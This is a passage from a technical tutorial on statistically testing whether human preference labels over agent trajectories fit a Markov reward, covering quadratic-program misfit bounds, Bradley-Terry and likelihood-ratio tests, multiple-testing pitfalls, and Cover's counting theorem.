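where the best trajectory has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and each trajectory's utility is at least ε above that of the next one down. The vertical bars denote length, so the program adds up the squared differences between utilities and returns. A program like this, with a squared objective and linear constraints, is a *quadratic program*, and solvers handle this kind efficiently. The rewards may differ from step to step, so the program covers all time-varying rewards. The minimum is the squared distance η*.

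For a fixed u, the best r is a least-squares fit, which Drago and colleagues write as r = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀu. With two or more steps, BᵀB never has an inverse, although they state that it does if B includes every trajectory. Every trajectory takes exactly one action in one state at each step, so the columns for each step add up to a column of ones. Because these sums are equal, B can't have full column rank. For example, adding 1 to every reward at step 1 and subtracting 1 from every reward at step 2 changes no return. The formula should instead be r = B⁺u, where B⁺ is the *pseudo-inverse*. This gives the shortest of the equally good reward vectors, all of which produce the same returns.

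Suppose that the traveller with the umbrellas ranks the four trajectories ab, ba, aa, bb from best to worst, and that the minimum gap ε is 0.1. Every Markov return gives ab and ba together the same total as aa and bb together. For the utilities, the first total exceeds the second by

1 + u(ba) − u(aa) − 0,

which is at least 1.1. The closest returns divide this excess equally among the four trajectories, so each return differs from its utility by 1.1/4 = 0.275. The squared distance is 4 × 0.275² = 0.3025.

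Drago and colleagues prove that an agent with the best policy for the Markov reward loses at most 2√η* in expected utility, compared with the best policy for u. The proof has three steps:

- Switching from u to the Markov return changes the value of any policy by at most the largest difference between the two on a single trajectory.
- The agent's policy is at least as good as any other under the Markov return, so it can lose only through two such changes, one for each policy. The loss is at most twice the largest difference.
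- The largest difference can't exceed the square root of the sum of all the squared differences, which is √η*.

In the umbrella example, the bound is 2 × 0.55 = 1.1. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so no policy can lose more than 1, and the bound is uninformative. Stopping at the second step of the proof gives a tighter bound, 2 × 0.275 = 0.55.

The actual loss depends on utilities that the ranking doesn't determine. All three rows below agree with the traveller's ranking and have a squared distance of 0.3025.

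| Utilities of ab, ba, aa, bb | Closest Markov returns | Trajectory with the highest return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.725, 0.625, 1.075, 0.275 | aa | 0.2 |
| 1, 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.725, 0.275, 0.725, 0.275 | ab and aa tie | 0 or 0.55 |
| 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.725, −0.075, 0.375, 0.275 | ab | 0 |

In the middle row, an agent that breaks the tie by choosing aa loses exactly 0.55, so the better bound can't be improved in general.

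The gap between the two bounds widens as the number of trajectories grows. With a million trajectories whose utilities each differ from the return by 0.01, the squared distance is 100 and the bound it gives is 20, although the loss can't exceed 0.02. A tester who cares about the loss should minimize the largest difference instead of the sum of squares. This is a linear program that minimizes one extra unknown, t, subject to −t ≤ u − Br ≤ t for every trajectory, and the loss is then at most 2t.

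The distance also depends on ε. Drago and colleagues say that it is zero whenever a Markov reward can represent the preferences, but this holds only if ε is small enough. Suppose that a robot passes three items, worth 4, 3 and 2, and may pick up each one. The eight possible trajectories have returns of 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, so a Markov reward produces this ranking. Dividing the returns by 9 gives utilities at least 1/9 apart, so the distance is zero for any ε up to 1/9. At ε = 1/7, however, the eight utilities must be equally spaced. No Markov reward produces equal spacing in this order, so the program reports a misfit.

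A small ε can make a real misfit look negligible. The earlier ranking of nine trajectories violates double cancellation, but the conflict involves only neighbours in the ranking, so the utilities can come very close to a Markov return. For small gaps, the squared distance is 1.5ε², which is 0.00015 at ε = 0.01. For these utilities, an agent trained on the closest Markov reward loses less than 0.025.

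That reassurance applies only to the utilities the program chose, which are the most favourable ones for a Markov reward. The labeler's utilities may be different, and a ranking alone can't determine which policy is better when outcomes are uncertain. Drago and colleagues give an example with three trajectories. One policy produces the best and the middle trajectory with equal probability, and another produces the best 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 0, the second policy is better, with an expected utility of 3.2 compared with 3. If the worst trajectory has a utility of −2 instead, the first is better, with 3 compared with 2.8.

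The quadratic program also makes no allowance for wrong labels. It requires a ranking without cycles, and a single misclick can create a cycle that leaves the program with no solution. A wrong label that creates no cycle is treated as a real preference and may increase the distance. Drago and colleagues leave statistical questions and learning the preferences from samples to future work. With real comparisons, a tester could reverse the fewest labels needed to remove all cycles, then require a gap of ε only between trajectories that the labeler compared. The distance would then describe the corrected labels, and any remaining errors would still count as preferences.

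## Statistical tests with repeated labels

A tester who counts reversals has to assume an error rate, and if that rate is too low, they can reject a correct Markov reward. They can avoid this assumption by collecting several independent labels for each pair. If 35 of 50 people prefer ab to aa, the estimated probability of that answer is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.065. The Markov assumption restricts these probabilities, so the tester can check whether the labels are consistent with it. They set the test's *false-alarm rate* (the probability of rejecting a hypothesis that is true) in advance, usually at 5%.

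Repeated labels can also test predictions of indifference, which a single label can't contradict. For example, a fixed reward without discounting implies indifference between the two orders of the patrol loops. If people were indifferent, fifty labels would split 35 to 15 or more unevenly with a probability of only about 0.007.

### Three assumptions about the noise

Suppose 50 people answer each of two questions from the umbrella example, and 35 prefer ab to aa and 35 prefer ba to bb. Under any Markov reward, the two differences in return are x and −x for some number x. The tester's assumptions about the choice rule determine how strongly the answers count against a Markov reward.

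The weakest useful assumption is that people pick the better trajectory at least half the time. This allows the noise to vary from question to question, perhaps because one pair of clips is harder to see. If x is positive, a Markov reward implies that the probability of preferring ba to bb is at most one half. If x is negative, it implies that the probability of preferring ab to aa is at most one half. To rule out a Markov reward, the tester must therefore show that both probabilities are above one half.

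If an answer has a probability of exactly one half, the chance of getting it 35 or more times out of 50 is 0.0033. Each majority is therefore significant by itself at the 5% level, and the p-value for the pair is also 0.0033. The tester doesn't have to correct for running two tests, because both must be significant to reject a Markov reward. Under a Markov reward, at least one of the two probabilities is one half or less, and the test of that probability is significant at most 5% of the time.

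A stronger assumption is that all questions share one symmetric choice rule, so that the probabilities for x and −x sum to 1. Under a Markov reward, the probabilities of "ab over aa" and "ba over bb" must then sum to 1, but the estimates sum to 1.4. The share of people who want b in s1 should also be the same whatever the robot did in s0, but it is 70% after a and 30% after b. These two preferences, which conflict with a Markov reward when they occur together, make up 70 of the 100 labels, whereas we would expect 50 under a Markov reward. By Hoeffding's theorem, the probability of 70 or more such labels is at most the probability of 70 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 0.00004.

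The two assumptions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that 45 of 50 people prefer ab to aa but only 27 of 50 prefer ba to bb. If noise may vary by question, people may see the first difference clearly but guess on the second question. The 27 of 50 could easily be chance (p = 0.34), so the tester can't reject. If all questions share a symmetric rule, people who detect a difference of x should detect a difference of −x equally well. The total of 72 out of 100 then has a probability below 0.00001, and the tester rejects.

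The third assumption is the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the log-odds of each answer equal the difference in return. The two log-odds must then sum to 0. Here each is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and they sum to 1.69. The standard error of log-odds estimated from k labels is 1/√(kp(1 − p)), which is 0.31 for each question and gives 0.44 for the sum, so the sum is 3.9 standard errors from 0. For this pair of questions, Bradley-Terry imposes the same constraint as the shared symmetric rule, because two log-odds sum to 0 exactly when the two probabilities sum to 1.

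Bradley-Terry becomes useful for certificates with more comparisons or unequal weights. Under a Markov reward, a certificate's weighted differences in return sum to 0, so the weighted log-odds must also sum to 0 under Bradley-Terry. If each of the four comparisons in the five-room example gets 35 of 50 labels, the log-odds sum to 3.39, with a standard error of 0.62. For the same four comparisons, a shared symmetric rule gives only an inequality. If three of the differences are positive, the fourth is negative and larger in size than any of them, so its probability plus the largest of the other three probabilities is at most 1.

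Relying on Bradley-Terry can cause a false rejection. In the one-state environment without discounting, suppose people prefer aab to abb 60% of the time and aab to bbb 90% of the time. Any reward that is higher for a than for b agrees with both majorities. The difference in return is twice as large in the second comparison, so Bradley-Terry requires twice the log-odds, which corresponds to 69%, not 90%. With 100 labels on each question, the discrepancy is 2.6 standard errors, so the tester rejects. The rejection may be due entirely to the choice rule, since another symmetric rule fits both percentages exactly. Swap quadruples are safer because they compare differences of equal size.

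Symmetry also depends on how the tester presents the clips. Suppose people are indifferent between all four trajectories but pick the clip on the left 70% of the time. If ab and ba always appear on the left, we would expect 35 of 50 labels to favour each of them, as in the example. Choosing the sides at random for each label makes the probability of preferring one trajectory, averaged over both positions, symmetric again even if people favour one side.

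### Separating history dependence from other misfits

When a dataset contains many pairs, the tester can check them all at once with *likelihood-ratio tests*. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed labels. The tester fits a smaller model and a larger one that contains it, choosing each model's parameters to maximize its likelihood. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the smaller model is true and there are enough labels, the statistic approximately follows a *chi-square distribution*, with *degrees of freedom* equal to the number of extra parameters in the larger model.

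The most general of three models gives each pair of trajectories its own preference probability, with no restrictions. The second gives each trajectory a utility and converts differences in utility into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry rule. The third also requires the utilities to be returns from a Markov reward. Statisticians have long used the last two. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) calls a model with a free utility for each item *unstructured*. In a *structured* model, which A. Springall proposed in 1973, an item's utility is a weighted sum of its features. If the items are trajectories and the features are visit counts, the weights are a Markov reward.

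Suppose that people label 60 pairs drawn from 30 trajectories, and that the pairs connect all the trajectories, so that a chain of comparisons links any two. The unrestricted model has 60 parameters. The utility model has 29, because adding a constant to every utility changes nothing. If the effective dimension is 12, the Markov model has 12. The three models lead to two tests:

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Degrees of freedom | 5% critical value |
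|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Additivity test* | Markov reward | Trajectory utility | 29 − 12 = 17 | 27.6 |
| *Utility test* | Trajectory utility | Unrestricted probabilities | 60 − 29 = 31 | 45.0 |

Only the additivity test is relevant to history dependence. A history-dependent reward can reproduce any trajectory utility, but if no trajectory utility explains the probabilities, a history-dependent reward can't explain them either.

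In the umbrella example, suppose that each of the four expected answers gets 35 of 50 labels. A utility of 0.85 for ab and ba and 0 for aa and bb reproduces all four percentages, so the utility test's statistic is 0. The best-fitting Markov reward makes all four trajectories equally good, and the additivity test's statistic is 32.9, above the critical value of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. Now suppose instead that 35 of 50 people prefer A to B, 35 of 50 prefer B to C, and 35 of 50 prefer C to A. The utility test's statistic is then 24.7, also with one degree of freedom. The best-fitting utilities are all equal, so a history-dependent reward would not improve the fit.

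Testing the Markov model directly against the unrestricted one would mix up these two problems. In the example with 30 trajectories, that test has 48 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 65.2. If the additivity statistic is 35 and the utility statistic is 28, the total of 63 is too low to reject the Markov model, although the additivity test clearly rejects it. If the two statistics are instead 15 and 70, the total of 85 rejects the Markov model, but the labels are no reason to prefer a history-dependent reward.

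The tester should look at the utility test first, because the additivity test's critical value assumes that the utility model is correct. The utility test may reject because preferences form cycles or because the choice rule is wrong. Bradley-Terry implies *strong stochastic transitivity*: if people prefer A to B and B to C at least half the time, they prefer A to C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. As Cattelan notes, choices can violate transitivity systematically when items have several aspects and different aspects dominate different comparisons. For example, a labeler might judge clips by speed when the speeds differ clearly, and by tidiness otherwise.

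Passing the utility test doesn't show that Bradley-Terry is correct. In the example with 60% and 90%, the two comparisons involve three trajectories, so the utility model fits them perfectly and the utility test has no degrees of freedom, but the additivity test still rejects. Before concluding that preferences depend on history, the tester should repeat the additivity test with other choice rules and check whether swap quadruples show the same conflict.

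#### Finding where the reward falls short

If the additivity test rejects, the tester will want to know which trajectories the reward scores wrongly. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, split each item's score into a part that its features explain and a residual. To make the split unique, they require the residuals to sum to zero and be uncorrelated with every feature. If the features are visit counts, a Markov reward fits if and only if every residual is zero.

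In the umbrella example, the residuals are about 0.42 for ab and ba and −0.42 for aa and bb, and the reward explains nothing. This pattern points to the interaction between the two actions. Fan and colleagues derive the statistical uncertainty of their estimates, which helps distinguish real residuals from noise. They require that no feature be a combination of the others and a constant, so the tester must first drop redundant visit counts. For example, if every trajectory passes through s0 once, the count of b there determines the count of a.

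The same framework can include features of the comparison itself, such as which clip was on the left. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) proves that the data determine both the utilities and the effects of such features when the columns representing the items (with one utility set to zero) and the columns representing the features are linearly independent. An indicator for the left-hand clip meets this condition if the sides vary enough. Differences in visit counts never meet it, because free utilities can already reproduce their effect, which is why Fan and colleagues need their extra constraints.

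#### When the chi-square approximation fails

The standard theory of likelihood ratios assumes a fixed number of parameters and a growing number of observations. In preference data, the number of trajectories often grows along with the number of labels. Yan, Li and colleagues (2012) show in *High-dimensional Wilks phenomena in the Bradley-Terry model* that the chi-square approximation still holds for some hypotheses. As the degrees of freedom p grow, (L − p)/√(2p) approaches a standard normal distribution, where L is the likelihood-ratio statistic. For 17 degrees of freedom, this gives a critical value of 26.6 at the 5% level, close to the 27.6 from the chi-square distribution.

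*Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) proves such results for two kinds of hypothesis, that a growing number of utilities have specified values and that a growing number of utilities are all equal. But *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) shows that the usual chi-square distribution is wrong for Bradley-Terry when the hypothesis specifies the values of only a few utilities while the number of items grows. The hypothesis that utilities are sums of rewards is neither of the two kinds covered by the 2023 proofs, so the tester can't assume the chi-square approximation holds.

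The tester can check the result by simulation. They fit the best Markov reward, use it to generate a thousand artificial datasets with the same pairs and the same number of labels per pair, and compute the test statistic for each. The 95th percentile of these statistics replaces the critical value from the table.

Unanimous answers can make utility estimates infinite. If a trajectory wins every comparison it appears in, the likelihood keeps rising as its utility grows. Cattelan describes two methods that keep the estimates finite. One penalizes extreme utilities, and the other reduces the bias of the estimates. The tester needs to use the same method on the real data and the simulated datasets.

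If the interface lets people answer "about equal", the tester can keep those labels by adding a threshold to the model and assuming that people give this answer when the difference they perceive is smaller than the threshold. Cattelan illustrates this with 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities where they might study abroad. If each "no preference" counts as half a win for each university, the estimated probability of preferring London to Paris is 0.66. With a threshold, the estimates are 0.61 for London, 0.28 for Paris and 0.11 for no preference. The additivity test works as before if both models include the threshold.

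### Makur and Singh's tests for a utility per item

The utility test has a modern counterpart whose guarantees don't rely on the chi-square approximation. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) tests whether comparisons of any kind of item follow Bradley-Terry. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the test to other known choice rules, including Louis Thurstone's, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal distribution.

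#### Distance and detection

Both papers measure how far the true choice probabilities are from the model. The 2025 version finds the utilities whose predicted probabilities come closest to the true ones, sums the squared gaps over all compared pairs (counting each pair in both orders), takes the square root and divides by the number of items. The result is roughly the typical gap in probability if people compare every pair, but it is much smaller if comparisons are sparse. For 60 pairs among 30 trajectories, a gap of 0.1 in every pair gives a distance of only 0.037, so distances from datasets with different designs aren't directly comparable.

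The *critical threshold* is the smallest distance at which some test's worst-case false alarm rate and worst-case miss rate add up to at most one half. When people compare every pair of n items k times, this threshold is proportional to 1/√(nk). Halving the smallest detectable distance therefore takes four times as many labels per pair or four times as many items. The proofs give no practical value for the constant, so a tester can't use them to calculate how many labels to collect.

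To compute the test statistic, Makur and Singh split the labels for each pair into two halves. They estimate the utilities from the first half and measure the misfit on the second. Simply squaring the gap between observed and predicted shares would overstate the misfit, because observed shares vary by chance even when the model is right. If Z of k labels in the second half favour an item and the model predicts a probability F, each pair instead contributes

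Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + F² − 2FZ/k.

For a given F, this equals on average the squared gap between F and the true probability. With 7 of 10 labels and F = 0.5, it is 0.467 + 0.25 − 0.7 = 0.017, while the naive squared gap is 0.04. The formula needs at least two labels per pair in the second half, so it can't be used on data with one label per pair.

In practice, they set the threshold by drawing random utilities, generating artificial labels, computing the statistic and taking the 95th percentile. This kept the false alarm rate close to 5% in their experiments. Using all the labels for both steps produced fewer total errors than splitting them, although their proofs depend on the split.

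#### The role of the comparison graph

The comparisons form a graph in which each trajectory is a point and each compared pair is a line between two points. Pairs that nobody compared can't be tested. If the graph has no loops, the compared pairs can't be tested either, because some set of utilities fits any probabilities along the lines. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around each loop must sum to zero, so each independent loop adds one condition. With 30 connected trajectories and 60 compared pairs, there are 31 independent loops, so the utility test has 31 degrees of freedom.

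*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) uses this structure, breaking the graph into loops to show how hard testing must be. Makur and Singh build on the technique. Their upper and lower bounds on the critical threshold agree for graphs in which every pair of nodes is joined by a line. For a single large loop, the upper bound is still proportional to 1/√(nk), but the lower bound is 1/√(n²k), so the true rate is unknown.

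The test in the 2024 paper needs a well-connected graph. Each item must appear in roughly the same number of pairs, and no large group of items may be connected to the rest by only a few comparisons. Random graphs on n items qualify if the number of pairs is at least a suitable multiple of n log n, which is far fewer than the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. The 2025 test remains valid even if the graph is disconnected.

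The loops give another way to set the threshold. Suppose the data contain three outcomes in which j beats i, k beats j and i beats k. Under Bradley-Terry, the reverse loop (k beats i, j beats k, i beats j) is just as probable. Makur and Singh repeatedly find such loops in the data, replace them with their reverses and recompute the statistic. This gives a range of values to expect if the model is true, without having to draw random utilities.

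#### Results on real data

In one-day international cricket from 1999 to 2017, the statistic for eight teams exceeded the threshold over most of the periods Makur and Singh tried. They attribute this partly to home advantage, which the Bradley-Terry model leaves out. The model fitted American football much better over short periods, but not over long ones, presumably because the teams' strengths changed. Basketball showed the same pattern in the 2025 paper.

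Makur and Singh also tested a leaderboard on which people compare answers from pairs of chatbots, repeating the random split many times. For small sets of the chatbots that appeared most often, about 10% of the splits gave a statistic above the threshold. For the top 21, about 60% did. The same labels can therefore pass or fail depending on the split, so a tester should fix the split, or a rule for combining several splits, before looking at the results.

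None of these datasets involves trajectories, and neither test can detect that a trajectory's utility isn't a sum of rewards. In the umbrella example, the four comparisons form a loop from aa to ab to bb to ba and back to aa. If each expected answer has a probability of 0.7, the log-odds around the loop are 0.85, −0.85, 0.85 and −0.85. These sum to zero, so the labels fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, although no Markov reward can produce them.

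The additivity test can also work without any loops. The comparisons "ab over aa" and "ba over bb" share no trajectory, so a test for utilities can't find an inconsistency between them, but a Markov reward still constrains the two probabilities jointly. A tester could adapt the 2025 statistic by replacing the free utilities with returns from a Markov reward. The published guarantees wouldn't cover this version, and the tester would have to find the threshold by simulation.

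### Several labels from one person

All the calculations so far assume independent labels. This is nearly true when fifty people each answer once, but not when one person answers the same question fifty times, because they may remember their first answer and repeat it. Cattelan points out that one person's answers to different questions are also likely to be related, especially when the questions share an item. For example, someone who particularly dislikes aa will tend to choose against it in every question that includes it.

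Ignoring the correlation between labels from the same person makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose five people answer "ab or aa?" ten times each, and another five do the same for "ba or bb?". If any two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of each estimated probability is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as with independent labels. If 35 of the 50 labels for each question again match the expected answer, the standard error of the summed log-odds rises from 0.44 to 0.84, and the sum is only 2.0 standard errors from zero instead of 3.9. Even 2.0 overstates the evidence, because the normal approximation is poor with so few people.

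A better design for a swap quadruple is to ask many people each question once and analyse the answers person by person. Suppose that 50 people answer both questions, and 24 give both expected answers, 4 give neither and 22 give exactly one, split evenly between the questions. Each question again has 35 expected answers. Under a Markov reward and a symmetric choice rule, someone who gives one expected answer with probability p gives the other with probability 1 − p, so the probability of giving both and the probability of giving neither are each p(1 − p). We would therefore expect an even split among the 28 people who gave both or neither. The probability that 24 or more of them would give both is then about 0.00009.

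This test allows p to differ between people, so it works even if they have different rewards. It assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know that person's p. Asking the questions far apart, with other comparisons in between, makes this assumption more plausible.

For larger datasets, Cattelan reviews two ways to model the dependence. One gives each person their own random deviation from the average utility of each item, so a person's answers are correlated when they share an item, but these models are harder to fit. The other adds parameters for the association between pairs of answers. Standard software can fit it, but the number of added parameters can be large. A simpler option is to estimate uncertainty by resampling people, with all their answers, instead of individual labels. This requires enough people for the sample to represent the variation among them.

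### Many tests and conflicts found in the data

If a Markov reward is correct, testing 100 swap quadruples at the 5% level should still produce about five false alarms. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a quadruple counts as evidence against a Markov reward only if its p-value is at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The umbrella example meets this threshold if the choice rule is shared and symmetric (p = 0.00004), but not if noise may vary by question (p = 0.0033). The additivity test needs no correction because it tests all the comparisons at once, though it may miss a strong conflict in one quadruple when many others fit.

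Trying many discount factors doesn't require a correction for multiple tests. A tester who runs the additivity test at 101 discounts can reject fixed rewards only if all 101 tests reject. If one of those discounts is correct, the test at that discount rejects at most 5% of the time, so all 101 tests reject together at most 5% of the time. Dividing the significance level by 101 would only make the test weaker.

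Collecting labels until the result becomes significant also raises the false-alarm rate. With five equally spaced looks at the data, each at the 5% level, the overall rate is about 14%. Makur and Singh prove error bounds that hold simultaneously for every number of labels, so a tester can look after each round and stop at any point. These bounds also contain constants that must be simulated, and they apply to the utility test. For the additivity test, the easiest solution is to fix the number of labels beforehand.

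The search for certificates is the hardest form of multiple testing to notice. A linear program run on the majority answers searches all the comparisons for a conflict. If it returns a certificate, testing that conflict on the same labels does not account for the search.

Suppose people are indifferent between all the trajectories in 100 separate swap quadruples, and for each quadruple the tester has 50 labels on each of two conflicting comparisons. In any one quadruple, the probability that at least 60 of the 100 labels support the conflict is 2.8%. The probability that this happens in at least one quadruple is 94%. A tester who picks the worst quadruple and reports p = 0.028 will therefore almost always find a statistically significant violation even though none exists.

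Fresh labels solve this problem. Before collecting them, the tester writes down the comparisons in the certificate, their weights, the expected answer to each, the number of new labels and the rule for rejecting. The tester then uses the new labels to test only that certificate. This test is valid however the tester found the conflict, because the new labels played no part in the search. In the umbrella example with 50 new labels per question, the tester can reject if the expected answer gets at least 32 labels on both questions. This rule has a false-alarm rate of at most 3.2%, even if noise varies by question. If the choice rule is shared and symmetric, a total of at least 59 expected answers out of 100 is enough to reject, with a false-alarm rate of at most 4.4%.

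The new majorities will usually be smaller than the old ones, because the search tends to select comparisons in which chance exaggerated the conflict. The tester shouldn't pool the old labels with the new ones, since that would reintroduce this bias. If new labels are impossible to get, the tester can randomly split the existing ones before the search, find certificates in one half and test them on the other. When several people contributed many labels each, the split should be by person, so that no one's habits affect both halves.

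## How much data the test needs, and of what kind

Passing the linear-programming check is evidence about the labeler only if the same comparisons could have failed with different labels. Some sets of comparisons pass with any labels, and many others pass with almost any labels.

### When no labeling can fail

Suppose the tester writes each difference vector as the first trajectory minus the second, before seeing the label. If these vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any set of target numbers, one per comparison, there is a reward vector whose dot products equal the targets. Setting the target to 1 where the labeler chose the first trajectory and −1 where they chose the second gives a reward that fits every label. With n independent comparisons, all 2ⁿ possible labelings therefore pass the test, including labels chosen by coin toss.

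A certificate is a set of weights that makes the difference vectors cancel, so labels can conflict only if the vectors are linearly dependent. The effective dimension d is the rank of the matrix of difference vectors, or the largest number of them that are linearly independent. Among n comparisons, there are n − d independent linear relations. If n = d, the labels cannot conflict, so some Markov reward function fits them whatever they are.

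The effective dimension can be much smaller than the number of rewards. The umbrella example has four rewards, but each trajectory takes exactly one action in each state, so only the difference between the rewards for a and b in each state matters. The effective dimension is therefore 2, and the four comparisons have two dependencies among them.

Short dependencies are more useful than long ones. Suppose m difference vectors are dependent, but any m − 1 of them are independent. Of the 2ᵐ ways to label these comparisons, only two conflict: the one that makes every weight positive, and its reverse. The share that conflicts is one half for m = 2, as in each conflicting pair of the umbrella example. It is a quarter for the three comparisons that violate double cancellation, an eighth for the five-room example, and about one in a thousand for m = 11.

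Some dependencies have nothing to do with history. If the labeler compares A with B, B with C, and A with C, the three difference vectors are dependent whatever the trajectories contain, and the only labels they exclude are cycles. To count the dependencies that matter, let T be the number of trajectories and c the number of separate groups into which the comparisons connect them. The number is

T − c − d.

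With 30 trajectories in one group and an effective dimension of 12, the additivity test has 17 degrees of freedom. When it has zero, Markov rewards can reproduce any trajectory utility on these comparisons. More labels or more pairs within the same groups won't help then. The tester needs new trajectories that reuse parts of the old ones, or comparisons that link separate groups.

### States that never recur

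Continuous states reduce this number to zero. Positions measured to the millimetre rarely recur, so an unrestricted reward can fit any labels that contain no cycle, as it can when video frames never repeat. Then d equals T − c, and a million clips would give no more information about history dependence than ten.

The usual remedy is to restrict the reward. A reward that is linear in 20 features has an effective dimension of at most 20, so if the comparisons connect 1,000 clips into one group, at least 979 dependencies remain. Dividing the room into cells makes states recur, but each cell then becomes a state, and a reward that depends on exact position may no longer be Markov.

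Another option is to limit how quickly the reward changes with position. This doesn't help with error-free labels, because the tester can scale down any reward to satisfy the limit without changing any comparisons. But under Bradley-Terry the size of the reward matters, because small differences in return imply nearly even choices.

Suppose a robot performs a swap quadruple with eight steps per trajectory, but repeats each part only to within 1 cm. If the reward changes by at most K per metre, the two log-odds in a conflict can sum to at most 16 × 0.01 × K = 0.16K. If each expected answer has a probability of 0.7, the log-odds sum to 1.69, so K must be at least 10.6. The tester can therefore rule out only Markov rewards whose rate of change stays below 10.6 per metre.

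### How often random labels pass

Between the sets of comparisons that can't fail and those that nearly always catch a random labeler, there is an exact count. Cover and Efron trace it to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli, who generalized it. Thomas Cover's 1965 paper on pattern recognition made it well known. If n vectors are in *general position*, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, the number of labelings that some reward fits is

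C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)],

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one vector at a time. Take a labeling of the first n comparisons that some reward fits. If one of the fitting rewards makes the new comparison a tie, a tiny change to that reward can break the tie in either direction, so both new labels fit. Otherwise only one label fits. Requiring a tie removes one dimension from the reward, so C(n, d−1) labelings allow both answers, and

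C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

The ratio C(n, d−1)/C(n, d) is therefore the share of fitting labelings that leave the next comparison open. No answer to an open comparison can contradict the Markov assumption. The table gives both shares for an effective dimension of 10.

| Comparisons | Random labelings that pass | Passing labelings that leave the next comparison open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.8% |
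| 15 | 91% | 87% |
| 20 | 50% | 65% |
| 30 | 3% | 39% |
| 100 | Almost none | 10% |

With 15 comparisons and ten effective dimensions, a tester has more data than free parameters, but random labels still pass the test nine times out of ten. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) shows that random labels keep fitting for 2d comparisons on average, where d is the number of effective dimensions. The change from passing to failing also becomes sharper as d grows. With three comparisons per dimension, random labels pass 3% of the time when d = 10 but only about 0.01% of the time when d = 40.

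Real trajectories are not in general position, because their visit counts are small whole numbers, the same steps recur, and different comparisons often have parallel difference vectors. For a given effective dimension, this can only reduce the number of labelings that pass. For example, if the new vector in the recursion is parallel to an old one, no fitting reward makes it a tie, so it adds no passing labelings. In the umbrella example, the formula gives 8 of the 16 labelings, but only 4 pass.

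A test that random labels pass less often isn't necessarily a better test of the Markov assumption. If a labeler judges the same two clips 20 times, random labels will almost always contradict each other, but an error-free labeler would always pass, however much their preferences depend on history. Random rankings are a more informative baseline than random labels because they contain no cycles.

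*The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) counts the rankings of n items that a weighted sum of d attributes can produce. All n! rankings are possible once d is at least n − 1. The share falls quickly with fewer attributes, and when d = 3, at most 1,742 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten trajectories are possible.

For four points in a plane, Cover's count gives 12 of the 24 strict rankings, but only 8 pass in the umbrella example. The four trajectories form a parallelogram, so each pair of opposite sides gives two parallel difference vectors, which impose the same constraint. A parallelogram meets Cover's stated condition for the plane, that no three points lie on a line, but the count also requires that no two of the lines connecting the points are parallel.

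Simulation avoids these complications:

1. Keep the compared pairs exactly as they are.
2. Give every trajectory a random utility, and label each pair accordingly.
3. Run the margin program and record whether the labels pass.
4. Repeat the last two steps 1,000 times.

If 950 of the 1,000 simulated datasets pass, a pass on the real labels is almost no evidence that they come from a Markov reward function. The simulation also handles ties, repeated pairs and features, which the formulas don't cover.

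### Learning a reward versus testing it

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, work out how many comparisons are needed to reveal the reward when they are chosen to keep that number as small as possible. They assume that a Markov reward exists and look for one that predicts the labeler's preference between every pair of trajectories. The reward may change from step to step, and any sequence of state-action pairs counts as a trajectory.

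For S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that with error-free labels a tester who fixes all the comparisons in advance may need at least

H × SA(SA − 1)/2.

At each step, the tester has to rank the SA state-action pairs. Comparing two trajectories that differ only at that step shows which of two state-action pairs ranks higher. If the tester skips the comparison between two that turn out to be neighbours in the ranking, their order stays unknown, so the tester has to compare every pair with every other. With 25 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 100 state-action pairs, which requires 4,950 comparisons per step and 49,500 in all.

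A tester who chooses each comparison after seeing the previous answers can use a sorting method. The lower bound is then proportional to H × SA × log₂(SA), which is about 6,600 here, although the proof does not specify the constant. If a labeler who follows the Bradley-Terry model could report exact choice probabilities instead of single answers, H(SA − 1) = 990 comparisons would be enough.

The bounds for error-free labels don't include the comparisons needed to learn trade-offs between steps. If p beats q at the first step and s beats t at the second, the labeler may still prefer either "p then t" or "q then s". Stopping early can also leave large errors. Drago and colleagues prove that leaving out any comparison from a minimal sufficient set can, in some environment, leave an error in the reward as large as the reward's whole range.

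Without the Markov assumption, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. Every trajectory must appear in at least one comparison, because its utility can't be inferred from the others. There are (SA)ᴴ trajectories, or 10²⁰ in this environment, so the labeler would have to make at least 5 × 10¹⁹ pairwise comparisons. Drago and colleagues restrict themselves to Markov rewards for this reason.

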